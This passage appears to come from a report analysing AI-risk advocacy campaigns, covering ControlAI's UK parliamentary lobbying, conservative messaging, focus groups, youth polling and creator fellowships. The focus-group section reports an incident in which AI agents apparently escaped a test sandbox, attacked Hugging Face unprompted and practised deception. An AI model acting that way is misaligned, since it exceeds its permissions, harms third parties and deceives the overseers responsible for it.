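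This result is consistent with the low ranking of extinction in Seismic's MaxDiff test. Most of ControlAI's signatories had heard a personal explanation and could ask questions, which may make a message persuasive even if it does badly as a slogan.

García Martínez's broader lesson is to change minor points on limited evidence but require much more before giving up a central message. This approach kept the campaign from acting on a bad prediction, but it could also keep a bad message in use, since people who dislike the word may decline to meet and ControlAI would never hear their objections.

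To build trust, García Martínez also recommends in the post admitting the limits of one's expertise, deciding in advance which parts of a proposal are open to compromise, and taking time for a coffee even when a meeting is short. Camp and colleagues mention an experiment that gives the advice about coffee some support. Lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking their staff to dinner, but not by lobbying the staff in the capitol building.

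### Comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff helped to found. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on a draft. The post discloses all this, and concludes that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction.

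The figures in the post support a more modest conclusion. Three of the eight campaigns are reasonably close comparisons, because they also collected the names of individual MPs in support of a policy. Zero Hour seeks support for a climate and nature bill, the People's Pledge campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on European Union membership, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, launched in 2005, sought a climate law. The table below shows how fast each campaign recruited MPs, based on lgonza's totals.

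| Campaign | Parliamentarians per month | MPs per month | Parliamentarians per year of parliamentary staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 7.8 | About 2.9 | About 31 |
| Zero Hour | 3.7 | 2.9 | 22 to 45 |
| People's Pledge | 7.3 | 7.3 | 17 to 29 |
| Big Ask | 9.8 | 9.8 | 6 to 12 |

ControlAI looks fastest at gaining supporters when its total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, and when the comparison excludes the Big Ask because that campaign's supporters only had to sign a parliamentary motion. Among MPs alone, ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. It used staff time well, but about as well as Zero Hour did. lgonza counts 16 months from December 2024, but García Martínez writes that ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians and asking them to sign in September 2024. Counting from September lowers its rate from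 7.8 to about 6.3 supporters a month.

Average rates also favour newer campaigns, because campaigns often recruit their most willing supporters first. Zero Hour's rate covers more than five years. ControlAI's rate might fall too as it reaches less sympathetic members, although García Martínez reports that it had risen up to February 2026.

lgonza has a fair reply, which is that the other campaigns started from stronger positions. When the People's Pledge began, 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Zero Hour began after Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency. ControlAI asked politicians to sign a statement about a danger that many of them had never heard of. All eight comparison campaigns were also well known and fairly successful, so they set a high standard.

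Adjusting for how much each campaign asked of politicians requires judgement. lgonza rates ControlAI's request that they sign its statement "high", the same as Zero Hour's request to support a specific bill. The People's Pledge gets only "moderate", though lgonza notes that 81 Conservative MPs defied their party to vote for a referendum. Someone with no connection to ControlAI might easily swap the ratings for ControlAI and the People's Pledge. It would be better to have several people rate the requests without knowing which campaign made them, and report how often they agreed.

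Recruitment speed is a poor measure of success. The government announced a climate change bill 18 months after the Big Ask began, and the bill became law in November 2008. The Big Ask had well over 100 staff and about 200,000 people writing to their MPs, so it gathered signatures less efficiently by lgonza's measure but with far more public pressure.

### From signatures to laws

ControlAI's supporters have repeatedly raised superintelligence in Parliament, and some MPs called for a ban during debates in December 2025. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says the group "sparked two debates in the UK House of Lords". García Martínez more cautiously says that members raised the threat in two Lords debates in January 2026. Only one of those debates was specifically about an international moratorium. Ministers had to answer questions about whether they would consider a ban, but the debates did not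 oblige them to act.

On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with drafting help from the group. The amendment, NC12, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or severe harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. lgonza calls this the first time Parliament had considered binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk, but notes that the Commons had not yet considered the amendment in early May. Any MP can propose an amendment, so proposing one shows that a campaign has committed allies but not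 necessarily a majority.

Sobel went further on 8 September 2026 and introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of AI systems that could seriously damage national security because they can displace or circumvent human authorities. It would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison, restrict work that leads towards such systems, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

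Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Supporting a ban was a much stronger commitment than signing ControlAI's original statement. ControlAI had evidently helped create a group of politicians willing to go beyond its first request.

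The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under a rule that gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on 13 November 2026. Pinsent Masons notes that backbenchers' bills very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

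ControlAI mostly briefs backbench MPs and peers, while AI companies concentrate on ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and roughly one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry representatives outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies, and ControlAI also briefed the prime minister's office. Still, a government with a majority can ignore a large group of backbenchers if its own members don't rebel.

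Other events were also pushing Parliament towards AI regulation, so the new interest is not all due to ControlAI. In September 2026 Parliament's joint committee on human rights demanded a comprehensive AI bill. *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (The News International, 2026) linked the demand to market panic about extinction. Pinsent Masons reports that financial regulators had recently issued warnings about the most advanced models, and that AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed cases of models taking sophisticated actions without being told to. ControlAI's influence is clearest where it wrote the text itself, as with Sobel's bill. Sobel might have taken up the cause without ControlAI, but he would have needed someone else to draft the law.

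### Canada and the US Congress

In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and Parliament held several hearings on superintelligence. ControlAI says more than 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign. This is a smaller share of the lawmakers it met than in the UK, but the Canadian campaign asks for a ban, and some lawmakers who met ControlAI before the campaign began may not have been asked to sign.

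Members of the US Congress are harder to meet in person than UK parliamentarians. With slightly more than one full-time employee over about nine months, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices. In the UK, nine in ten of its introductory briefings went directly to parliamentarians. In Washington, it has mostly had to persuade staff, who then have to explain superintelligence to the member without ControlAI present, perhaps in a few sentences.

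In September 2026 Pinsent Masons reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was expected to introduce a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act within weeks. The firm thought the bill was unlikely to progress because the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress favoured AI development.

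## What works with conservatives?

Most conservative voters in the United States already want the government to check powerful AI systems. In a Future of Life Institute poll published in May 2026, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block a model that threatened national security (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). These figures may overstate support, because the institute campaigns for such tests and few people would object to blocking a model that the question describes as a threat. Still, the results fit the independent surveys in which Republicans rated AI about as risky as Democrats did.

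Turning this worry into law is harder, partly because many conservatives distrust federal regulators. Republicans have controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress since January 2025, and the Trump administration wants AI companies to build quickly. Campaigners have therefore looked for arguments and speakers that appeal to the president's supporters.

### Arguments and messengers

Republican officials have often argued from harm to children. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and former school counsellor, objected that it would undo protections for children that the state had just passed. She told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that it was important not to "beta-test on our kids". Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, joined 16 other governors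 in arguing that states should keep the power to protect their citizens. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Senator Marsha Blackburn treats AI regulation as ordinary product safety. In her office's *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that companies in almost every industry, from aircraft to coffee pots, have a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, and that Big Tech is the exception. The Alliance for a Better Future, which calls itself "pro-family", launched in March 2026 with a video of parents telling Congress how chatbots had harmed their children, according to its announcement, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026).

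Religious arguments are more about human dignity than safety. Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative organiser who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that much of the right's unease comes from the belief that God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who covered AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast, called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind one of "the most blasphemous endeavors".

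Conservatives who make religious arguments do not all want the same policy, so a campaigner who wants a ban on superintelligence cannot assume that religious allies want one too. A group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House in May 2025 to urge caution, but they wanted AI to keep "accelerating responsibly" rather than slow down. Allen told Transformer that he has never been convinced that AI will ruin humanity.

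Conservatives' distrust of Big Tech draws on older grievances. Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, wrote in The Washington Times (2026) that the billionaires now shaping AI policy had silenced Trump after the 2020 election. She also covered electricity prices, lost jobs and children who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and mentioned human extinction in one sentence.

Kremer also made a national security argument. AI companies' allies say regulation would help China win, and she replied that the same people want to sell China the chips it needs. Other groups combine several of these arguments. In *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, promised to protect families, human dignity and national security while supporting innovation.

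Distrust of powerful elites can also turn conservatives against regulation. Robert Maginnis, a fellow at the Family Research Council, a Christian conservative group, is suspicious of technology companies too. But in The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026), he argues that giving the federal government the power to approve AI models would make the danger worse. He points out that the IRS once singled out Tea Party groups for scrutiny. Campaigns that portray elites as untrustworthy therefore need to explain why people should trust federal inspectors.

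### Geoffrey Miller's talk

In September 2025, Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, spoke about superintelligence at the National Conservatism conference in Washington. The conference had about 1,200 registered attendees, including staff from the Trump administration. Miller introduced himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent, and argued that superintelligence would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion.

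He began with extinction, but acknowledged that many people find it too speculative or distant to worry about. He then asked the audience to suppose that humanity survived and the industry got the future it hoped for. He spent the rest of the talk linking that future to things national conservatives already feared.

| Subject | What Miller said would happen | Existing conservative concern |
|---|---|---|
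| Education | AI tutors would teach children the values of the San Francisco Bay Area | Progressive influence over schools |
| Work | AI systems would multiply, take every job and leave families living on state payments | Immigration and the welfare state |
| Marriage | AI partners would make human ones seem inadequate | Fewer marriages and children |
| Religion | Developers would build a false god | Loss of Christian faith |

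Miller's request was as radical as any in the AI safety movement. He wanted the world to stop developing superintelligence and conservatives to treat its developers as traitors and apostates. He answered the objection that China would build it anyway by arguing that neither China nor the US would have reason to cheat on a ban once it understood that the winner of the race would lose control too.

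This is a strong form of moral reframing. Miller's comparison of AI systems to immigrants who never assimilate would offend many progressives, so he could hardly reuse it with them. He also appealed to religious faith, although he is agnostic.

Miller thought the talk went well because listeners asked good questions and conservative media followed up. Those are signs of interest, but nobody measured the audience's opinions before and after, or compared this talk with a plainer one. According to The Decoder, he later signed Humans First's letter to Trump, which made a much smaller request, for government testing.

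### Focus groups and a real incident

The research company Engagious tested the opposite order, with present harms first and catastrophe later. It showed scripts to conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July 2026. It then rewrote the scripts and held a second round on 13 and 20 August.

The July script argued that people should take catastrophe seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious does not explain the difference, but conservatives may have been reluctant to trust the heads of technology companies, even on the dangers of their own products. If so, the best-known statement on extinction risk from AI has a weakness with this audience, because company heads are among its most prominent signatories.

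In August the company replaced these warnings with an event from July, when OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to, according to the newsletter Obsolete. ARI (2026), a policy group that supports AI safeguards, noted in an open letter calling for a federal investigation that the incident began in a testing environment and that OpenAI reported it. The focus group script described a model that escaped its "sandbox", an enclosed test environment, then hacked others and practised deception.

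Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that warnings of a future catastrophe no longer seemed like fearmongering to them. The August script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.

A real example may well persuade conservatives more than an executive's prediction, but these tests cannot show how much more, because they had no control group and the August script changed in other ways too. For instance, it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not think applied to them, with a claim that AI is "dehumanizing." The published summary does not give group sizes or name the client who paid for the research.

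The small number of conservatives makes the comparison even more doubtful. If each round included 20 conservatives, and 8 found catastrophe plausible in July and 14 in August, even that rise would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A survey experiment could resolve this by showing the executives' warnings to one random group of conservatives and the Hugging Face story to another. With about 1,100 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a six-percentage-point difference.

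The participants' views on policy are more useful to campaigners. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly, and they liked specific rules better than "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. The scripts proposed six measures:

- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reporting of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stricter export controls on AI chips
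- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does not
- more local control over data centres

In the first round, people supported these measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, so a campaign that wants only these six may not need to convince conservatives that AI could kill everyone. That argument might still matter if it motivates people to contact a representative, or if the campaign wants a ban, but Engagious does not report testing either possibility.

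Conservatives were more concerned about China than liberals were. Some conservative men worried that the United States would restrain itself while China did not. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, so a campaigner may be able to answer this worry by proposing a treaty, as Miller tried to do.

### Five anonymous quotations

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, tested arguments on a much larger sample of almost 6,200 Americans (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*). The survey combined a national sample with larger samples from Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah, which vote Republican, and Michigan, which is closely divided. Respondents read five statements about AI in random order without learning who had made them.

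| Speaker | Main claim | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must use moral judgement and respect life | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Scientific progress driven by AI could greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser | The country should cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
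| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be the best thing civilisation has created, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

The pope's lead is little evidence of how persuasive he is, since nobody knew the words were his. His statement asked developers to "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work", which few people would oppose and which does not require a law. Hawley's result is more striking because more voters accepted his harsh accusation, that AI is "against the working man, his liberty and his worth", than accepted Altman's hopeful claim about science.

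Nearly as many people disagreed with Andreessen's statement (31%) as agreed with it. But the five statements differ in length, tone and subject as well as in their stance on AI. Toscano and Stone report results only for voters as a whole, so the test does not show which statement conservatives preferred.

In the survey, Trump's and Harris's supporters both strongly favoured regulating AI companies, and about 80% of all respondents wanted Congress to make the companies liable for harm to children. Seventy percent chose major fines as the penalty if a chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% did so if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support for fines in the five Republican states was often higher than the national average in both cases.

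The power plant result suggests that conservatives do not dismiss every story about an AI system escaping control. The question described a specific event, and respondents only had to say who should pay for it, which is easier than accepting a prediction that AI will end humanity. The Hugging Face story may have worked in a similar way.

The same survey tested hypothetical candidates in an experiment. Each person heard about one Democrat or Republican with one position on AI, chosen at random, and said whether it made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Trump voters responded well to Republicans who would make AI companies liable for harming children.

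Republicans in the 17 states where Trump did best opposed candidates who wanted to block state AI laws, while Republicans in Democratic states favoured those candidates. This may be because Republicans in Texas or Utah trust their own legislature to write AI laws, while those in California would welcome a federal law that overrides Democratic ones. If so, Sanders's argument for state power works best where Republicans run the state.

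Random assignment makes these comparisons between positions fair, but Toscano and Stone advise treating people's predictions of how they would vote "with a grain of salt". In a real election, voters would also know the candidates' positions on abortion, taxes and immigration. The institute has campaigned against blocking state AI laws, and Toscano later signed the Humans First letter. He and Stone say they tried to word the questions neutrally, and several respondents complained that the survey favoured the industry.

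### A trial of climate ads

No published field experiment has tested ads about AI on conservatives. The closest study is Matthew Goldberg and colleagues' *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (2021), which tested a month-long campaign of online climate videos shown to Republicans in two competitive congressional districts. The videos featured speakers with credentials that conservatives respect, including a retired Air Force general and an evangelical climate scientist. The researchers surveyed 1,600 people and found that the ads had raised, by several percentage points, Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, human-caused and harmful.

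The trial is encouraging for AI campaigners because people saw the ads in their daily lives, not in a research setting. Some Republicans also changed their beliefs, even though they had heard their own leaders argue the other side for years.

Other parts of the result may not carry over to AI. Many Republicans doubted that climate change was happening, so the ads could correct a basic belief. Most Republicans already think AI is developing too fast, so campaigners instead need to persuade them that the government should act. The climate trial also measured beliefs about the problem more than support for any law, and it did not track how people voted.

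The trial also cannot show that the campaign worked because its speakers were conservative, since the researchers compared it with no campaign and did not test the same videos with progressive speakers or a general message. Public First Action's Republican committee, Defending Our Values, could test this by showing two versions of an AI ad in randomly chosen postcodes and surveying Republicans in each.

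### The origins of Humans First

Humans First began as an attempt to reach the left and right together. Joe Allen told Transformer that he started discussing the idea in summer 2025 with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI. In January 2026, Zhang and a colleague incorporated what became Humans First. The center also gave it a startup loan.

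Members of the center asked Steinhauser who could lead the conservative half, and he suggested Kremer. She had helped build the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that began in 2009, and had founded Women for Trump. She also obtained the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. Steinhauser wanted her for her skill at bringing ordinary people to protests. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led the other half.

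Humans First launched publicly in March and held nine town halls that month, Spitfire News reported. At one meeting in a New York church hall, Allen represented Trump's supporters, and one organiser had come from the Sunrise Movement, a climate group that opposed Trump. A month later, the group relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" with Kremer in charge, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026).

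Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the original plan was "a great idea" in theory but that the left and right use different words and work in different ways. She told Transformer that supporters of each side would not trust leaders with official ties to the other. The progressive half began to form its own organisation. McCoy left, as did Allen, who had wanted a movement outside the parties.

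Attacks from the right seem to have hastened the split. The conservative writer Jordan Schachtel accused Humans First of astroturfing, or presenting a funded campaign as a grassroots movement, in his Dossier essay *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. He pointed out that the Center for AI Safety had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving grew out of effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways to do good, which many on the right regard as progressive. Schachtel concluded that Humans First was a way to advance censorship while appearing conservative. NBC News reported that Sacks shared the essay while he was still Trump's AI adviser.

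Kremer replied that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, that he had not donated to the center for several years, and that the group was already independent when she joined. "I'm not for sale," she told the Washington Examiner. She later acknowledged to Transformer that Humans First had not repaid the center's loan, and would not say how large it was. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

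Schachtel is right about where Humans First came from. Staff of an AI safety nonprofit set it up, lent it money and looked for a conservative to lead part of it, and the group could have explained this more openly. His claim that the concern about AI is fake is much weaker. Allen was warning about AI before the group existed, and polls by several organisations find that Republicans worry about the technology. Transformer found more than 30 people with varied politics at a Humans First protest against a data centre in New Jersey in July 2026. They had come to oppose the data centre, and few of them knew much about the organisation.

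The group continued to draw criticism after it became openly conservative. Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* accused it of using a left-wing network to arrange protests. By August, conservative outlets were disavowing the group, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). When people complained about anti-Trump signs at its protests, its spokesperson, Chris Barron, argued that Trump's own movement had grown by winning converts.

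This history shows a problem with choosing a messenger from inside the audience. Kremer's record makes her loyalty to Trump hard to question, but listeners can still ask who recruited her. Her record also worries some conservatives who favour free markets, as well as the progressives who objected to her group's role in the New Jersey protest. An experiment that tells participants only the speaker's party would miss these reactions, which depend on the speaker's history and on who is paying.

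### The letter to Trump

On 18 May 2026, more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, Kremer and more than 30 pastors, asked the president to require government testing and approval of dangerous AI models before release. In a letter organised by Humans First, they called AI executives "unelected elites" and praised Trump's "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership", Axios reported. They asked him to treat the most powerful systems as seriously as nuclear technology and aircraft, and listed bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure among the dangers.

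Trump was already considering an order on AI testing. Anthropic had developed a model called Mythos with unusual hacking abilities. Officials had spent weeks negotiating a system in which companies could choose to submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported this system, which was weaker than the compulsory approval Humans First wanted.

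Three days after the letter, Trump postponed the order indefinitely. Kahn reports that Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had called him to object. Sacks feared that voluntary tests would work like a licence and that a later government could make them compulsory. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The industry's allies had also made a national security argument, and the president listened to them.

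Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Participation remained voluntary. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that nothing in its section on advanced models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also selects models for review by their hacking abilities, so it could miss models that are dangerous in other ways.

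Humans First therefore lost on its main demand, which shows that a group speaking for the president's supporters can have less influence than a few people who can telephone him. The letter may have helped keep some kind of order alive after the postponement, but Mythos and the security agencies were also adding pressure for one, and nobody has shown that the signatures made a difference.

Transformer reported that the administration later became somewhat more willing to intervene, for example by placing export controls on models it considered dangerous. How the administration's testing works remains unclear to the public. In September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the lack of information (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

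In October, Humans First published a broader "America First AI Policy" that included export controls and visa restrictions, according to *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026). Both measures fit views on China and immigration that many Trump supporters already hold, and neither requires them to trust a federal agency to decide which American models the public may use.

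## What works with young people?

Many campaigns about young people and AI target their parents and grandparents instead. The GUARD Act, a bill before the US Congress, would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots disclose that they are not human. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the Office of Senator Hawley, reports that a Senate committee passed the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 while parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched. The National Parents Union took credit in *NPU Applauds Bipartisan Senate Committee Vote Advancing GUARD Act* (2026), saying that the senators passed the bill "because parents refused to shut up and go away". Seismic's message test also found that messages about children did best with women and people aged 65 and over.

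That campaign may succeed without persuading anyone under 30, and some teenagers may resent it. EFF, a digital rights group, objects that the bill would cut minors off from AI tools they use every day and make companies collect sensitive identity data. The Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, supports the bill, but its executive director, Sam Hiner, defended young people's control over their own lives, where the parents had asked Congress to protect their children. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Foushee (2026), he opposed AI companions "designed to addict and isolate us".

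### What under-30s think

Many young Americans use AI regularly, and their feelings about it are becoming more negative. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29, found that 51% used AI at least weekly, about the same as a year earlier. Over that year, the share who felt angry about AI rose and the share who felt excited fell. Park found a similar change among adults under 30.

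| Opinion | Earlier | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (ages 18 to 29) | 39% (2024) | 55% | Park |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years (ages 18 to 29) | 61% (2024) | 73% | Park |
| AI makes me angry (ages 14 to 29) | 22% (2025) | 31% | Gallup |
| AI makes me excited (ages 14 to 29) | 36% (2025) | 22% | Gallup |
| The risks of AI in the workforce outweigh the benefits (employed people aged 14 to 29) | 37% (2025) | 48% | Gallup |

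The rise in concern has mostly brought young adults into line with everyone else. In 2024 they were much less worried than people over 50. By 2026 they were about as worried as people in their thirties and forties, and 59% of those aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited. Campaigners may therefore find young people easier to interest than in 2024, but not necessarily easier to interest than older people.

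Gallup found that 18% of daily AI users felt angry about AI, compared with 59% of those who never used it. Using AI may make people like it more, or people who dislike it may avoid it. Either way, a campaign that tells young people to stop using chatbots would ask about half of them to give up a weekly habit. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports that 71% of Americans aged 18 to 34 were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier. Many evidently use AI comfortably while worrying about its effect on the economy.

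Pollsters have measured young people's fears about work better than their other fears about AI. Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) surveyed 2,040 people aged 18 to 29 and found that 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans. Fewer saw a threat from outsourcing (48%) or immigration (31%). Only 14% expected AI to create more opportunities for them than it took away, while 44% expected the opposite. In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), Gallup's Zach Hrynowski notes that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest about AI and suggests that worse prospects for entry-level workers may be the reason.

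These fears partly rest on other people's experiences. In the poll Talev describes, 27% said that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, but only 3% had lost one themselves. A campaigner would be wrong to quote the 27% as a measure of job losses, because one dismissed worker can have dozens of friends, and people may blame AI for a dismissal that had other causes.

AI also competes with more familiar worries. A year after the first Harvard survey, 64% of young adults called AI replacing jobs a serious threat to their long-term financial security (The Harvard Crimson, *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds*, 2026). More of them named rising prices (79%), the power of large corporations (68%) and trade wars (68%) (Peck and Talev, *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump*, 2026). A message about companies using AI to replace young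 workers would touch on both job loss and corporate power. That may be why the Blue Rose script about a rigged economy seems well suited to this age group, although the published results do not show how young viewers responded to it.

There is less evidence on how young people see larger dangers. The youth polls mostly cover work, learning and trust, and hardly cover losing control of AI. Seismic's small sample of people aged 18 to 24 ranked extinction somewhat higher than older groups did.

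### Distrust and the problem of what to ask for

Young people doubt the institutions that campaigners want them to use. Harvard Kennedy School reports that in spring 2026 only 15% of people aged 18 to 29 said they could always or usually trust the government to act rightly, a record low for its poll. In the autumn, 34% trusted that the midterm elections would be fair. One in three said they would definitely vote, down from 40% before the 2022 midterms.

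Many young people appear to want strong action from a government they don't trust to deliver it. In the same autumn poll, 57% supported a public health insurance programme for everyone and 54% supported a tax on very large fortunes.

This makes the request at the end of a message especially important. *Disillusion runs deep among young Americans* (Boles, 2026) reports that the leaders of Harvard's Institute of Politics think the key is to persuade young adults that taking part can bring about change. ControlAI drew a similar lesson from briefing lawmakers. A campaign might tell students about a state AI law and how its supporters helped pass it, instead of giving them another reason to be afraid. Nobody has published a test comparing these two approaches with young people.

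### Encode's move away from student volunteers

Encode, the best-known youth-led group in AI politics, gave up on mass volunteering. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose harms such as biased algorithms in criminal justice. The Hindu reported that by 2023 it had close to 900 active members in 30 countries, most of them students, and drew inspiration from youth campaigns on climate and gun control. The release of ChatGPT during Revanur's first year at university convinced her that she had underestimated the technology, and she came to worry about catastrophic risks too.

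Revanur told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, that Encode could get many students to phone their members of Congress. But unpaid volunteers were hard to organise, and she found it "really hard to translate that into genuine political outcomes". She also became uneasy about claiming to speak for the public, whose views on AI are varied and often half-formed. Encode now has about ten staff, who write policy, lobby and build coalitions. It brings people such as bereaved mothers, musicians and religious conservatives to lawmakers to speak for themselves.

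Encode lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among its successes. All three laws regulate companies developing the most advanced AI. Encode's role is clearest in California, where it formally co-sponsored SB 53. Co-sponsors there can help negotiate a bill's wording, which outsiders can rarely do elsewhere. Even a critical report, the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), used public records to link Encode to coordinated campaigns for AI regulation in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Records like these show that Encode worked on a law, but not whether the law would have failed without it.

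Revanur says SB 53 "wasn't an against-all-odds victory". The governor had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, the year before, and then appointed experts whose report recommended much of what became SB 53. New AI models had also made legislators more anxious. Encode and its allies had to give up a requirement for outside audits. Revanur argues that the campaign for SB 1047 built the coalition and relationships that helped SB 53 pass. This is plausible, though advocates can say the same about almost any defeat that comes before a win.

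Encode's record is good evidence that young people can become effective lobbyists, but weaker evidence that student volunteers are ineffective. Encode relied on volunteers when few voters cared about AI, and it began getting laws passed after ChatGPT had put the subject in the news. A volunteer network might achieve more now that young people are angrier. Encode also changed its staff, methods and goals at around the same time, so it is unclear from its history which change mattered.

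The Young People's Alliance has less of a public record on AI. It endorsed the GUARD Act, which gives the bill's sponsors a youth group to quote but does not show that the group persuaded any legislator.

### Borrowing a creator's audience

Other campaigners try to reach people through the online creators they already watch. The Frame Fellowship trains and supports creators in the San Francisco area. According to a fundraising page on Manifund, the fellowship is organised by Manifund itself, Mox and Explainable, and ControlAI is one of its partners. The first group of about a dozen fellows spent eight weeks there in early 2026 and included former climate activists and someone who had made videos about romance novels.

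During those weeks, 60% of each fellow's output had to be about AI's effects on society, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Videos about either workplace automation or catastrophe counted, so a fellow could meet the rule without mentioning extinction. The other 40% could cover the subjects that had first attracted their followers. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mainly discusses AI in relation to work. About 70% of her audience are women, and many live in Africa or belong to the African diaspora, groups the AI safety movement has seldom reached.

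*The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* reports that the first fellowship produced more than 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views. That is about 27,000 views each on average, though a few popular videos may account for most of the total. It also reports that 60% of the fellows later received funding or contracts from groups such as the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which shows that the fellowship supplied communicators whom campaigners wanted to hire. The organisers thought well enough of the results to run a second round, which lasted ten weeks and ended on 15 November, according to *Meet the fellows*.

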